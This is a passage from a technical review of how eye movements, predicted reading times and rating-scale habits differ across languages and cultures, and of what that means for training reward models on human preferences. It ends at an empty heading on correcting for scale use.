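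Arabic fits the word-length explanation less well. Most Arabic words are fairly short, since writers normally leave out the vowels. Yet AlJassmi, Warrington and colleagues (2021) report in *Effects of word predictability on eye movements during Arabic reading* that readers in earlier experiments skipped fewer than 10% of words, compared with 20–30% in languages that use the Latin alphabet. They suggest that Arabic words may be hard to identify from the corner of the eye because the letters join up, some letters differ only in small dots, and the consonants that carry a word's core meaning can be spread throughout it.

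Their own two experiments used sentences in which the context made a word either very predictable or very unlikely. Students in Dubai looked at the predictable words for less time, as readers of English do. They were also more likely to skip predictable words, but only in the second experiment, which used simple words of three or four letters. A developer who estimated normal skipping rates from word length alone would therefore probably overestimate them for Arabic.

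### Separating the language from the laboratory

In the first wave, the data for each language came from a single laboratory. The 46% therefore includes any effects of the university, its students, the instructions and the screen. The correlation with word length is hard to attribute to such differences, and Siegelman's team found that font size, screen size and viewing conditions did not explain it. But other differences between the samples may have nothing to do with language.

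The Norwegian readers skipped many words and made short fixations. They answered only 65% of the questions on the translated texts correctly, while every other group in the first wave averaged between 70% and 90%. The researchers suspect that the Norwegians were reading superficially. They were unpaid volunteers, while almost every other laboratory offered money, gifts or course credit, but nobody tested whether this affected how they read.

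The Korean readers also skipped many words and read quickly, but they understood the texts about as well as most other groups. They read this way because Korean words are short, whereas the Norwegians were probably paying less attention. The comprehension questions let researchers tell these cases apart, but chatbot users don't normally answer such questions. Adjusting each country's figures to the same average would not help either, because it would hide the Norwegians' inattention as well as removing the effect of short Korean words.

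In the second wave, Siegelman and colleagues began to address the problem by recruiting further samples of English, German, Russian and Spanish readers at different universities, and two separate samples of Hindi readers. If two groups of Hindi readers differ as much as Hindi and Serbian readers do, language cannot be the main cause. The 2025 release includes the data for such comparisons but no estimate of how much of the variation is due to language and how much to site.

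Nearly all the participants were young and well educated, so they do not represent the public. They may represent paid raters better, since the raters in OpenAI's 2022 survey were also mostly young graduates. They match those raters less well in geography, because neither of the first two waves of MECO includes a laboratory in the Philippines or Bangladesh, the home countries of many of the raters, or in any African country.

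MECO also measures differences between readers more reliably than differences between words. The researchers compared each reader's averages on odd-numbered and even-numbered words. In the second wave, the correlations were above 0.9 for every measure at every site, after a statistical correction for using only half the words at a time. The researchers also split the readers into two halves and checked whether both halves skipped, reread or lingered on the same words. After the same kind of correction, the average correlation was 0.71. It was 0.59 for simplified Chinese and 0.53 for traditional Chinese, compared with 0.81 for Basque, though all three samples had 38 or 39 readers.

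These word-level figures already average over dozens of people, so the record of one person reading one answer would be much noisier. A developer who wants to know which sentence in an answer bothered a user would need that noisier record. Gaze is a better guide to who is reading. Jakobi and colleagues list several studies in which machine-learning systems used eye movements to infer a reader's native language or proficiency. A model trained on gaze could therefore learn to recognise groups of readers when its developer wanted it to learn what they thought of the text.

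### How much text a reader takes in at a glance

The perceptual span is the stretch of text around the point of gaze from which a reader takes in useful information. Psychologists measure it with a moving window. A computer tracks the reader's gaze and shows normal text only around the current fixation, masking the rest, for example with rows of the letter x. Reading slows down if the window is too small, so the span is the size of the smallest window that allows normal reading.

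Beginning in the 1970s, George McConkie and Keith Rayner used this method to show that skilled readers of English need about four letters to the left of the fixation and 15 to the right. Tsang and Yan (2026) review the later work in *Enhanced near-foveal sensitivity in older Chinese readers*, including these estimates for other languages:

| Language | Text already passed | Text still to come |
|---|---|---|
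| English | 4 letters | 15 letters |
| Uighur (read from right to left) | 5 characters | at least 12 characters |
| Tibetan | 3 characters | 7–8 characters |
| Japanese | 5 characters | 6 characters |
| Chinese | 1 character | 3–4 characters |

The perceptual span tends to be narrower in scripts with more complex characters. The first estimate for Chinese, three characters ahead, came from experiments with only 11 readers each, and a later study with greater statistical power raised it to at least four. Much of the gap between English and Chinese disappears when the span is measured in words. Most Chinese words have one or two characters, so readers of both languages can see about two words ahead.

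The span also depends on the direction of reading, as Paterson, McGowan and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reading Direction and the Central Perceptual Span in Urdu and English*. Twelve Urdu speakers at the University of Leicester, mostly postgraduates from Pakistan, read 120 sentences in each language. The researchers blurred everything outside the window because Urdu letters join and change shape, so replacing them with other letters would have distorted the text. Participants read English at their normal speed when the window extended to the right, and Urdu when it extended to the left.

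Because the same people read both languages, differences between individuals cannot explain the reversal. The result is also evidence against the idea that the span extends further to the right in every language because words on that side reach the left half of the brain first, which usually handles language better. Twelve readers is a small sample, but earlier experiments with Hebrew and Arabic had found the same leftward span.

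Paterson's team also published figures for the same people reading normal, unmasked text. The Urdu and English sentences both averaged 11 words and had almost the same average number of characters. Yet participants made an average of 20.2 fixations per sentence in Urdu and 10.9 in English, with average durations of 272 and 233 milliseconds. Multiplying these averages gives a total fixation time of about 5.5 seconds per Urdu sentence and 2.5 seconds per English sentence. English was the participants' second language, and they answered more than 90% of the comprehension questions correctly in both languages.

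The difference may come from the flowing Urdu script, or from postgraduates at a British university spending more of their time reading English. Either way, a developer who compared how long these people spent on Urdu and English answers would see a twofold difference unrelated to the quality of the answers. Gaze is also an incomplete record of what someone has read, because readers take in some words without fixating on them. A program designed for English might allow for this by assuming that the reader has previewed the words to the right of each fixation, but Urdu runs from right to left, so those are mostly words the reader has already passed.

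Age can also change reading speed within a single language. Tsang and Yan compared 53 older readers in Hong Kong (average age 65) with 40 university students. The older group read more slowly, but both groups read about as well with four upcoming characters visible as with the whole line. The older readers gained more from seeing a third upcoming character, while the students gained more from a fourth. MECO's samples consist of students, so they cannot show such age differences.

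### What readers of different languages have in common

Some psychologists argue that these differences are mostly superficial and that the underlying process of reading is universal. Simon Liversedge and colleagues made this case in 2016 with an experiment in Chinese, English and Finnish, three languages with very different writing systems. Native speakers read passages closely matched for meaning. Their eye movements on individual words differed a great deal across languages, but they took a similar time to read sentences with the same meaning. MECO's small differences in fixation time are consistent with this view. The time spent on a whole passage of known content may therefore be a safer way to compare users across languages than word skipping or words per minute.

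Readers of different languages also slow down at unexpected words. Researchers measure unexpectedness by surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

Suppose that after "She spread butter on her", a language model gives "toast" a probability of one half and "passport" a probability of 1 in 1,024. The surprisal of "toast" is 1 bit and that of "passport" is 10 bits, so surprisal theory predicts that people will spend longer reading "passport". In 2023, Ethan Wilcox and colleagues tested the theory in 11 languages with data from MECO's first wave and found that surprisal helped predict reading times across them.

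Mandarin Chinese appeared to be an exception, because two studies had found no reliable effect of surprisal. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the question in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*. They trained Chinese language models of five sizes and used them to calculate surprisal for three collections of eye-tracking data, recorded as people read a detective novel, news reports and MECO's encyclopedic texts. Adding surprisal to word length and frequency improved predictions of reading times for all three collections and every model size. The earlier null results therefore seem to reflect the data or methods of those studies rather than something peculiar to readers of Chinese.

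However, the best model depended on the text. For total reading time in the novel, the improvement from adding surprisal rose from 1,216 with the smallest model to 2,642 with the largest, on the statistical scale that Zhu and colleagues used. For the MECO texts, it fell from 100 to 28. The amount of data affects these figures, so they are comparable only within a collection. A developer might use surprisal to subtract the time that unexpected words normally take, and treat the remainder as a sign of the reader's interest. That remainder would depend on which language model was used to calculate surprisal.

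### Reading English as a second language

Many of the people who rate chatbot answers in English grew up speaking another language. MECO L2, the second-language part of MECO, records how non-native speakers read English. After reading the texts in their first language, participants read 12 English passages from materials for college placement tests and answered two multiple-choice questions on each. Kuperman, Schroeder and colleagues describe the second wave of data in *New Data on Text Reading in English as a Second Language*. The two waves together cover 1,204 people with 19 first languages, including native English speakers for comparison.

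The researchers left out people who had grown up bilingual in English, were studying English at university or had lived in an English-speaking country for more than six months. Even so, the participants' experience with English as a second language varied widely. Most of the Indian participants, for example, had been taught in English since primary school.

The groups differed much less in what they understood than in how they read. In 11 of the second wave's 16 samples, participants answered an average of 70% to 75% of the questions correctly. But native speakers in Britain read faster, skipped more words and reread less than most of the other groups. The first wave had shown the same contrast. Two groups of German speakers were exceptions, matching or exceeding the British sample on some measures.

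Similarly, individual readers' comprehension was only weakly correlated with their eye movements. The correlations ranged in size from 0.03 to 0.35, and even the highest corresponds to only about 12% of the variance. They are low partly because 24 questions measure comprehension imprecisely, but how smoothly someone reads English is still a weak predictor of how well they have understood it. People with better English vocabulary and spelling read more efficiently, while reported motivation was only weakly related to eye movements. A developer who trusted quick raters more than slow ones, or treated slow reading as a sign of a confusing answer, would partly be sorting people by their practice in English.

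In *Bilingual Language Models Capture Cross-Linguistic Influence in Second-Language Reading*, Issam, Winther and Frank (2026) report that a reader's first language also has specific effects on how they read English. They trained small language models on English and one other language, then used each model's surprisal to predict the reading times in MECO L2. A model trained on the reader's first language generally made better predictions than one trained on a different language. For total reading time, the matched model's surprisal added significant information in 77% of the comparisons, and the mismatched model's in 64%.

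Matching did not improve predictions for the first fixation on a word. It helped more with measures that include later fixations, which psychologists associate with fitting a word into the sentence. This complicates using rereading as a sign of what a person thinks of an answer, because those later measures include rereading. Bilingual models had the greatest advantage over English-only models for people with intermediate English, and the advantage varied with how much the reader's native script overlapped with the English alphabet. The effects were small. Issam and colleagues measured how well models predict reading times, so their results cannot be used to identify which words or constructions gave a particular group trouble.

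MECO participants read factual prose to answer questions about it, and none of them compared two answers or said whether they liked what they read. A rater, by contrast, may skim one answer, check a claim in the other and go back to the first. MECO can help a developer estimate how long a Hindi speaker would normally spend on an English paragraph. If that person spends twice as long, the extra time could be a sign of interest, confusion or disagreement, and the developer can't tell which from the experiments.

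## Reading behaviour as a training signal for reward models

Most attempts to train reward models on reading behaviour use predicted rather than recorded eye movements. A separate model predicts how long a person would look at each word, and the reward model receives those predictions along with the text. A few research groups have recorded people's eye movements while they read and judged chatbot answers, but nearly always in English.

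### Predicted reading times

*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) introduced GazeReward, the best-known system of this kind. An ordinary reward model splits a prompt and an answer into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding and calculates a score from the embeddings. GazeReward adds a second set of embeddings, which represent reading behaviour.

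The process begins with a gaze generator, a model that uses the same prompt and answer to predict the total reading time for each token. One of the study's two generators also predicts the number of fixations, the length of the first fixation, the share of readers who look at the word, and the time before the eyes move past it.

The generator and the reward model may split words into different tokens, so GazeReward transfers the predictions from the generator's tokens to the reward model's. For example, one generator splits "astrophotography" into three tokens, with predicted times of 11.23, 11.49 and 10.16 on its own scale. The reward model uses five tokens for the same word, so each gets a fifth of the total, or 6.58. A small network turns these figures into embeddings the same size as the text embeddings. GazeReward either places them in front of the text embeddings or adds the two sets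 together. The reward model then trains on the raters' choices as usual, while the generator stays fixed.

A reward model built on Llama 3 picked the preferred answer in English OpenAssistant conversations 65.5% of the time without gaze data and 71.5% of the time with the best set of gaze features. On HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 62.4%. The OpenAssistant test set has only 416 pairs, so the six-point gain is about 25 pairs, but average accuracy improved for every combination of model and features reported for the two datasets.

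Both generators learned only from recordings of people reading English. One used four collections with 73 readers in total, and the other used three with 114. A few readers may have been reading in a second language, because one collection, GECO, includes Dutch-English bilinguals. OpenAssistant has conversations in 35 languages, but Lopez-Cardona's team removed all non-English text to suit the generators. They write that the method's value for other languages needs further investigation.

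The generator calculates reading times from the text alone, so they contain no information about the raters, and GazeReward uses the same times for two raters who disagree about an answer. The improvement probably comes from making some patterns, such as how hard each word is to read, easier to learn from about 6,600 training pairs, though part of it could come from the extra network. The comparison with a reward model that had no gaze input cannot separate these explanations, but a comparison with shuffled reading times could.

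GazeReward therefore cannot detect when a particular Bengali speaker hesitates over a sentence. If a developer used it for Bengali answers without a new generator, the reading times would still be based on how a small group of people read English.

### Spreading reading time over nearby tokens

GazeReward assigns all the time spent on a word to that word's own tokens, although a reader's perceptual span covers nearby text as well. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*. They spread each token's predicted time over its neighbours with a bell-shaped curve, called a kernel:

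weight = e^(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance in tokens from the token the reader is looking at, and σ sets the width of the curve. Earlier and later tokens have separate widths, which the reward model learns during training. The researchers then rescale the weights to keep the total reading time the same.

On the OpenAssistant data, the kernel's average widths were 0.80 for earlier tokens and 3.47 for later ones. With these widths, a token three places ahead gets 69% as much weight as the central token, while a token three places back gets 0.1%. Average accuracy rose from 69.2% with the original GazeReward method to 74.8%. The kernel resembles the perceptual span in English in that it extends further ahead than back.

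However, a kernel with the same width on both sides already reached 74.2%. Lee's team trained each version six times, and the remaining difference of 0.6 points is smaller than its standard error of about 0.9. Even the full gain is somewhat uncertain, because the original method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.9 points between runs. Most of the benefit seems to come from smoothing the predicted times, which reduces the effect of errors on single tokens.

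Results on two other datasets also make it hard to treat the kernel as a measurement of human attention. On HelpSteer2, the kernel was wider for earlier tokens (3.18) than for later ones (1.85), although the text was in English and the generator was the same. Lee and colleagues suggest that HelpSteer2's pairs offer weaker contrasts to learn from. The largest gain, from 65.7% to 74.2%, was on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated the answers, so that gain cannot come from reconstructing how human raters read.

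### Predicted gaze during reinforcement learning

A single score for a whole answer provides little guidance about which words earned it. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, divided the score among the tokens according to their predicted reading times:

token's share = e^(its reading time) / sum of e^(reading time) over all tokens

If three tokens have predicted times of 1, 2 and 4, their shares are about 4%, 11% and 84%. Verbs and nouns had the highest predicted values on average, and words such as "the" and "to" had very low ones.

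This method reduced the training a Llama model needed to reach a stable level from about 41 steps to 22, compared with 28 using a GazeReward-style reward model. A separate reward model, not used in training, scored the finished models about equally, so the main benefit was faster training. Galliamov's team removed non-English examples because the generator had been trained only on English, and they list this restriction as a limitation.

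The formula could give different results for slower readers. If a developer trained a new generator on people who take 50% longer over every word, the three times would rise from 1, 2 and 4 to 1.5, 3 and 6. The last token's share would then rise from 84% to 94%, even though the relative effort is unchanged. The developer could prevent this by putting both generators' times on the same scale before applying the formula.

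### Recording people as they judge answers

Reading behaviour can contain information that the text lacks. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded it for *OASST-ETC Dataset*, using English prompts and answers from OpenAssistant. They tested 26 people and kept data from 24, all of whom had at least a master's degree from an institution that taught mainly in English. Each person read pairs of answers one at a time and chose between them.

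Readers spent about a fifth of a standard deviation more time per word on the answers labelled as rejected. The labels came from OpenAssistant's original volunteers, so the analysis compares one group's reading with another group's preferences. The preferred answers were longer, and people may spend less time per word on a long text because they skim the end. Reading times from a gaze generator showed a weaker difference. On the pairs where all three assigned readers agreed, the difference was still significant in the recorded data but not in the generated data.

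Eye trackers are expensive, so de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) used a computer mouse to collect PreferRead, the dataset they describe in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. The screen blurs all the text except a small area around the cursor, which participants move as they read. The researchers recruited 300 native English speakers, 80% of them white, to judge 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Three people judged each pair.

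Participants reread the prompt or an answer in 54% of trials, meaning they left it and later returned to it for at least a second. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the rejected one in 25%. This may be a final check before choosing. They also skipped more words in rejected answers, mostly towards the end, perhaps because they had already decided.

Participants who agreed with each other reread more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two answers more often and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. De Langis's team suggest using such patterns to identify unreliable judgments. Everyone in the sample was a native speaker, so the data cannot show whether the same figures would work for people reading in a second language.

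The strongest evidence that recorded behaviour can improve a reward model comes from *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded Mechanical Turk workers' mouse movements, and their gaze through webcams, as they asked chatbots about topics of their choice. The final dataset has 1,336 questions from 59 people. When answers were shown side by side, reward models that used only the text identified the preferred one about 55% of the time, and one that also used behaviour reached 64%.

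Mouse data contributed more than gaze data, especially for long answers, because people had to scroll to read them. Reading patterns varied widely between people. Some read steadily to the end, some kept going back, and some barely read the answer. The researchers trained and tested on different questions, but not necessarily on different people, so the 64% does not show how well the model would work for a new population.

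### What a long reading time means

Developers who use reading time as a signal have to decide whether a longer time counts for or against an answer. Chang's team expected people to spend longer on answers they like, while the OASST-ETC readers spent longer per word on rejected answers. In *AlEYEgnment*, Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025) treated long fixations and rereading as signs that a sentence was ungrammatical.

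Even within one study, two measures of reading time can have opposite relationships with quality. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, recorded the eye movements of 38 students in English-medium degree programmes. Texts that readers looked at for longer per pixel were more likely to be the ones that earlier raters had preferred, while texts with a longer total fixation time were less likely to be. The researchers had predicted the opposite for time per pixel, expecting faster reading to indicate better writing.

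Reading in a second language adds another possible meaning. Suppose a developer treats any answer that takes more than 400 milliseconds per word as confusing. In this invented example, the two readers find the same answer clear and the same answer confusing:

| Reader | Clear answer | Confusing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Native English speaker | 320 ms per word | 420 ms per word |
| Second-language reader | 450 ms per word | 590 ms per word |

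The threshold gives the right result for the native speaker but classifies both answers as confusing for the second-language reader. If the developer discards judgments from confused readers, this reader's choices disappear from the data. If the developer instead treats long reading times as a sign of interest, this reader appears to like both answers.

Comparing each reader with their own usual speed solves this part of the problem, since the confusing answer takes both people about 31% longer. It does not help when a clear answer contains rare words. "Notwithstanding" might slow the second-language reader to 590 milliseconds per word without changing the native speaker's pace. The extra time might be a reason to use simpler words, but it wouldn't show that the reader disliked the advice.

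Mixing native and second-language readers can also distort methods that do not treat slow reading as a sign of bad text. Bondar's team trained a language model to move its internal representations of two sentences further apart the more people's eye movements on them differed. Each participant read only one sentence from each pair, so every comparison was between two people. If one was a fluent native speaker and the other a slow second-language reader, their eye movements could differ greatly even when the sentences were equally good.

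### What should carry over to other languages

A kernel that gives more weight to later tokens should also cover upcoming text in languages written from right to left, so reversing it for Hebrew would be a mistake. Computers normally store Hebrew and Arabic text in reading order, which means the next token in the file is the next one a person reads, even though it appears further left on the screen.

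Recorded gaze is different because it starts as positions on a screen. The software for OASST-ETC corrects a common error, in which the tracker places a fixation on the wrong line. If the gaze seems to change lines but has moved to the right, the software assigns the fixation to the previous line. For Hebrew or Arabic, the rule would need to test for movement to the left instead. Chang's team also found that people read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one. Arabic readers might start with the answer on the right, so a developer should check which answer people read first before reusing features labelled "left" and "right".

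The kernel's width is less likely to carry over, because Lee's team measure it in tokens. If a tokeniser uses one token for a typical English word and four for a typical word in another language, two words ahead is two tokens in English and eight in the other language. With the width learned from OpenAssistant, a token two places ahead gets 85% of the central token's weight, and one eight places ahead gets 7%. Lee and colleagues propose measuring distance in letters in future work, but the widths would still differ between languages, since Chinese readers take in far fewer characters at a glance than English readers do. A developer with preference pairs in the new language could relearn the width, but the predicted times would still come from English readers unless the developer also replaced the generator.

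In OASST-ETC, total reading time correlated with word length at 0.43 on average, so Finnish answers, which have longer words, would probably produce longer times per word than English ones, regardless of what readers thought of them. The ranking of words by reading time within a text may carry over better between languages, because nouns and verbs probably take more effort than grammatical words in many of them, and the effect of surprisal also appears across languages.

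Thresholds for skipping need particular care because developers use them to exclude people. De Langis and colleagues ignored any stop of less than 160 milliseconds on a word and dropped trials in which participants had read less than 10% of the words. Chang's team identified poor work partly by the share of characters that workers had viewed, and eventually removed 24 of their 83 workers. The same cut-offs could remove more people in a language with a high skipping rate, such as Korean. The task also affects how much people skip, since the OASST-ETC readers skipped about half the words in English.

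Returning to a favoured answer before choosing it may carry over between languages better than other reading signals, because it seems to reflect how people make decisions and depends less on the script. Second-language readers might also return to an answer because they did not understand it the first time, so a developer would still need to check whether the signal is reliable for them.

### Testing the signal across languages

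No published study appears to have tested whether a gaze-based reward signal works across languages. *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (2026) comes close in one respect, since its experiment included both native and second-language readers. But the experiment was about how easy stories were to read, not which answers people preferred. All the stories were also in English, because the gaze model needed English eye-tracking data.

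A direct test would use the same prompts and pairs of answers, carefully translated, in languages such as English, Finnish, Arabic and Mandarin. Native speakers of each language would read and choose between the answers while an eye tracker recorded them. A further group would read the English version as a second language. Researchers would then train four reward models for each language:

- one with text only
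- one with text and reading times from an English-trained generator
- one with text and reading times from a generator trained on that language
- one with text and shuffled reading times

If the English-trained generator improved predictions for Arabic as much as an Arabic-trained one did, and both did better than shuffled reading times, the signal would carry over from English to Arabic. If shuffled times worked equally well, the gain would have little to do with reading. If only the Arabic-trained generator helped, developers would need eye-tracking data for every language they serve. *MultiplEYE* (2025) describes an international project to record natural reading in many languages with one procedure, which could supply data for such generators, although researchers would still have to collect the preferences.

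To test recorded behaviour separately, researchers could train a reward model on the English speakers' choices and eye movements, then evaluate it on each of the other groups. They should compare its errors for native and second-language readers of the same English answers, since an average over everyone could hide a failure for the smaller group. Bilingual participants who judged answers in both their languages would help separate the effect of language from differences between people.

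The test sets would have to be larger than GazeReward's 416 pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75%, researchers would need about 1,250 pairs per model in each language if they tested the models on separate pairs. They would need fewer if they tested the models on the same pairs.

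## Survey studies of how people in different countries use rating scales

Asking raters for a score avoids having to guess what their reading times mean, but the score depends partly on how each rater uses the scale. For decades, survey researchers have compared how people in different countries use rating scales, mostly with questionnaires about work, school and personality. They use the term "response style" for a habit that affects a person's answers regardless of the question's topic.

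Extreme responding is a preference for the ends of the scale, such as 1 and 7 on a seven-point scale, and midpoint responding is a preference for the middle. Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Someone who agrees that a chatbot's answer is too long, and later agrees that it is too short, is probably acquiescing.

### Differences between countries

Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, analysed questionnaires from 5,162 high-school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. Each student answered 57 questions about school and daily life on seven-point scales. The table gives the average number of times a student chose the midpoint or an end point.

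| | Japan | Taiwan | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint (4) | 17.0 | 15.0 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| End points (1 or 7) | 13.0 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 15.0 |

Chen's team call these differences small. That is fair for the end points, which the Canadian students chose no more often than the Japanese students did. The difference between Japan and the United States in how often students chose the midpoint is larger, at nearly 0.9 of the standard deviation among students within a country.

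To see whether these habits distorted comparisons of average scores, the researchers merged the three points on each side of the middle, so that a 5 counted the same as a 7, and then dropped the midpoint answers. The number of questions on which the American and Japanese averages differed significantly stayed at 47, while the number for the United States and Canada fell from 27 to 16. Scale habits therefore mattered most where the groups' opinions were already close. Developers often face similarly small differences when they compare two competent chatbot answers. The method also does not correct for acquiescence, because merging the points does not change which side of the scale someone chose.

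Later researchers tried to explain such differences using the cultural dimensions of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. In *The Relation Between Culture and Response Styles*, Johnson, Kulesa and colleagues (2005) analysed about 18,000 questionnaires from employees in 19 countries. They found more extreme responding in countries with high power distance, where people accept large inequalities of power, and in those with high "masculinity", Hofstede's term for valuing achievement and competition over care. Acquiescence was more common in collectivist countries and less common where power distance, masculinity or the wish to avoid uncertainty was high.

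Anne-Wil Harzing's 2006 study of 26 countries agrees with Johnson's team about collectivism but conflicts with their other findings. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, Harzing's summary of the study, reports more acquiescence in countries with high power distance and high uncertainty avoidance. The psychologist Peter Smith had also linked acquiescence to uncertainty avoidance in 2004. Part of the conflict may come from how the researchers measured acquiescence. Johnson's team counted people who agreed with both of two opposed statements. Smith averaged the answers in surveys without such pairs, which makes acquiescence harder to separate from sincere agreement. Johnson's acquiescence data also covered only ten countries.

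Harzing's results show the risk of treating a continent as one population. Japan had the least acquiescence and the most midpoint responding of all 26 countries. People in mainland China and Hong Kong also favoured the midpoint, but people in India and Malaysia showed nearly the opposite pattern. Within Malaysia, ethnic Chinese respondents generally fell between Malays and respondents in China. A single correction for "Asian raters" would average over some of the largest differences in the study.

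### The language and format of the question

The same study found that people chose the midpoint more often in English questionnaires and the end points more often in their native language. People with better English gave more extreme answers and fewer middle ones, which suggests that some respondents chose the middle because they were unsure of the wording.

Surveying people in English rather than their native language can make countries look more alike than they are. Harzing and collaborators in 24 countries gave business students a questionnaire about values and ideal jobs in either English or their own language. *Language effects in international mail surveys* (Harzing, 2018) reports that differences between countries were larger in the native-language version for 64 of the 68 questions. One possible reason is that people adapt their answers to the culture they associate with English.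 A company that collects all its ratings in English may therefore underestimate how much its raters disagree.

Translation also causes problems, because the labels on a scale do not have exact equivalents in other languages. In a 1996 study, people judged how strongly positive various labels were. The English words "good" and "very good" scored 74 and 87, while their standard Japanese translations scored 91 and 101. Since the Japanese for "good" was slightly stronger than the English "very good", a Japanese rater might reasonably withhold it from an answer that an American would call good.

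The form of the question can also change which cultures acquiesce. *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* (Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, 2016) studied 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. Participants rated how far they agreed with 19 statements, then how much each of 21 people described in short portraits resembled them. Roughly a quarter of the variation in each response style was between cultural groups, and most was between members of the same group.

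Acquiescence was higher with ordinary statements in cultures that value harmony, similarity to others and openness to influence. It was higher with the portraits in cultures that emphasise self-reliance and being the same person in every situation. Extreme responding changed much less between the formats. The two sets of questions also differed in content, which could explain part of the contrast, though Smith and colleagues point out that a difference in content should have affected extreme responding too. Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, likewise found that national differences in response style were not stable across question formats. A developer therefore can't take a country's acquiescence score from a published survey and subtract it from that country's ratings of chatbot answers.

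### Local standards and the meaning of a score

People can also give different scores because they compare things with different standards, which Steven Heine and colleagues called the reference-group effect in 2002. A person who says "I am punctual" usually means punctual compared with the people around them, so equally punctual people in two countries may rate themselves differently. Ratings of a chatbot's politeness could vary in the same way. If formal apologies are normal in one country and rare in another, raters may give a single "sorry" 40 out of 100 in the first and 70 in the second.

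Differences in people's standards plausibly affect how they rate themselves, but they don't explain every odd result. Richer countries with longer life expectancy tend to have lower average scores for self-reported conscientiousness, and one proposed reason is that people there hold themselves to stricter standards. René Mõttus and colleagues tested this in 2011 by asking students in 20 countries to rate both themselves and a set of fictional people. If strict standards were responsible, students in countries with low self-ratings should also have rated the fictional people harshly. They found only modest support for this explanation.

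Psychologists say that a questionnaire has measurement invariance when the same score means the same thing in every group. Liu, Harbaugh and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles*, describe four levels, each of which adds a condition to the one before. Suppose several questions measure how helpful people find an answer:

- Configural invariance: the questions form the same pattern in each group, so that all of them reflect helpfulness.
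- Weak invariance: each question is as closely tied to helpfulness in one group as in the other.
- Strong invariance: people who find the answer equally helpful give the same average response to each question.
- Strict invariance: the amount of random error is also the same.

Averages from two countries are comparable only if strong invariance holds. The usual tests for it require several questions about the same quality, so a developer who collects a single overall score per answer cannot run them.

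Even a failed invariance test is hard to interpret, because the way people use the scale can cause the failure. Liu's team simulated two groups of 3,000 people for whom four questions about mathematics worked identically, then altered some of the answers to imitate two response habits. On a four-point scale, answers of 1, 2, 4, 3 became 1, 1, 4, 4 for people who favor the ends and 2, 2, 3, 3 for people who avoid them. These habits alone made the groups appear to violate invariance. Both were common in the survey behind the simulation, where 20% of American students used only the end points for the four questions and more than 10% of students in Hong Kong used only the two middle options.

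### How scale use can reverse a result

Suppose five people score two answers from 0 to 100.

| Raters | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters, each | 45 | 60 |
| Two raters, each | 95 | 35 |
| Average of all five | 65 | 50 |

Answer A has the higher average score, although three of the five people prefer B. The two who prefer A influence the average more because they score the answers 60 points apart, compared with 15 for the other three.

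A common remedy is to standardise each rater's scores by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. With only two scores from each person, this amounts to counting votes, because the preferred answer always becomes +1 and the other −1. B then averages +0.2 and A −0.2, which reverses the result.

Whether the reversal is an improvement depends on why the two raters used such a wide range. If they come from a country where people readily use the ends of the scale, the original average gave their preference extra weight because of a habit. But suppose the question was about a child's medicine, B gave a dangerous dose, and only these two raters noticed. Then the 60-point gap was the most useful information in the data, and standardising removed it.

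More ratings from each person help distinguish between these explanations. If the two raters usually give other answers similar scores, a gap of 60 points is unusual for them and will still stand out after standardising, but it won't if their scores always vary this much. Even wide variation may reflect stronger feelings about most answers than other people have, and standardising removes that difference too.

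### Scores, strength labels and forced choices

How people use rating scales directly affects any reward model that learns from average scores. A developer can avoid much of the problem by turning each person's scores into a preference pair before combining them. In the example, this gives three pairs in favour of B and two in favour of A. Someone who gives most answers a 4 out of 7 will still produce few usable pairs, because many of their scores will tie.

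Strength-of-preference labels, such as "slightly better" and "much better", bring back differences in how people use rating scales, even when the rater has chosen between two responses. Under Anthropic's early rule of discarding comparisons at the weakest level, these differences affect which judgments are kept. If people used the middle of a strength scale as often as Chen's students used the midpoint, discarding middle answers would remove 30% of Japanese judgments and 21% of American ones. If the two groups began with equal numbers of judgments, 47% of the remaining data would be Japanese and 53% American.

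Yes-or-no questions have no midpoint or gradations, but acquiescence can still bias the answers. A rater who tends to agree may say yes to both "Is this answer harmful?" and "Is this answer safe?", so the label could depend on which question was asked.

A forced choice between two answers avoids all of these problems, because there is no scale to use and no statement to agree with. Raters can still have position habits, such as picking the first answer when they are unsure. Showing the answers in random order keeps this habit from favouring either answer, but makes preferences look weaker. Suppose 75% of a group's considered choices favour A, but in a fifth of trials people pick whichever answer comes first. A's share falls to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 70%, and the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula shrinks from 1.10 to 0.85. If the habit is more common in one country, that country's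 preferences will seem weaker than they are.

Raters may also show deference in a forced choice by picking the answer that sounds more authoritative or the one they think the company wants. Randomizing the order of the answers does not correct this. Smith's team found cultural differences in acquiescence, which makes it plausible that deference also varies between countries, but their questionnaires did not include choices between answers.

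Choices and scores can also disagree for reasons unrelated to how people use rating scales. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people sometimes choose one option but give the rejected option a higher rating. Asking for choices instead of scores may therefore change what people consider, and the choices are not necessarily more accurate.

### Correcting for scale use

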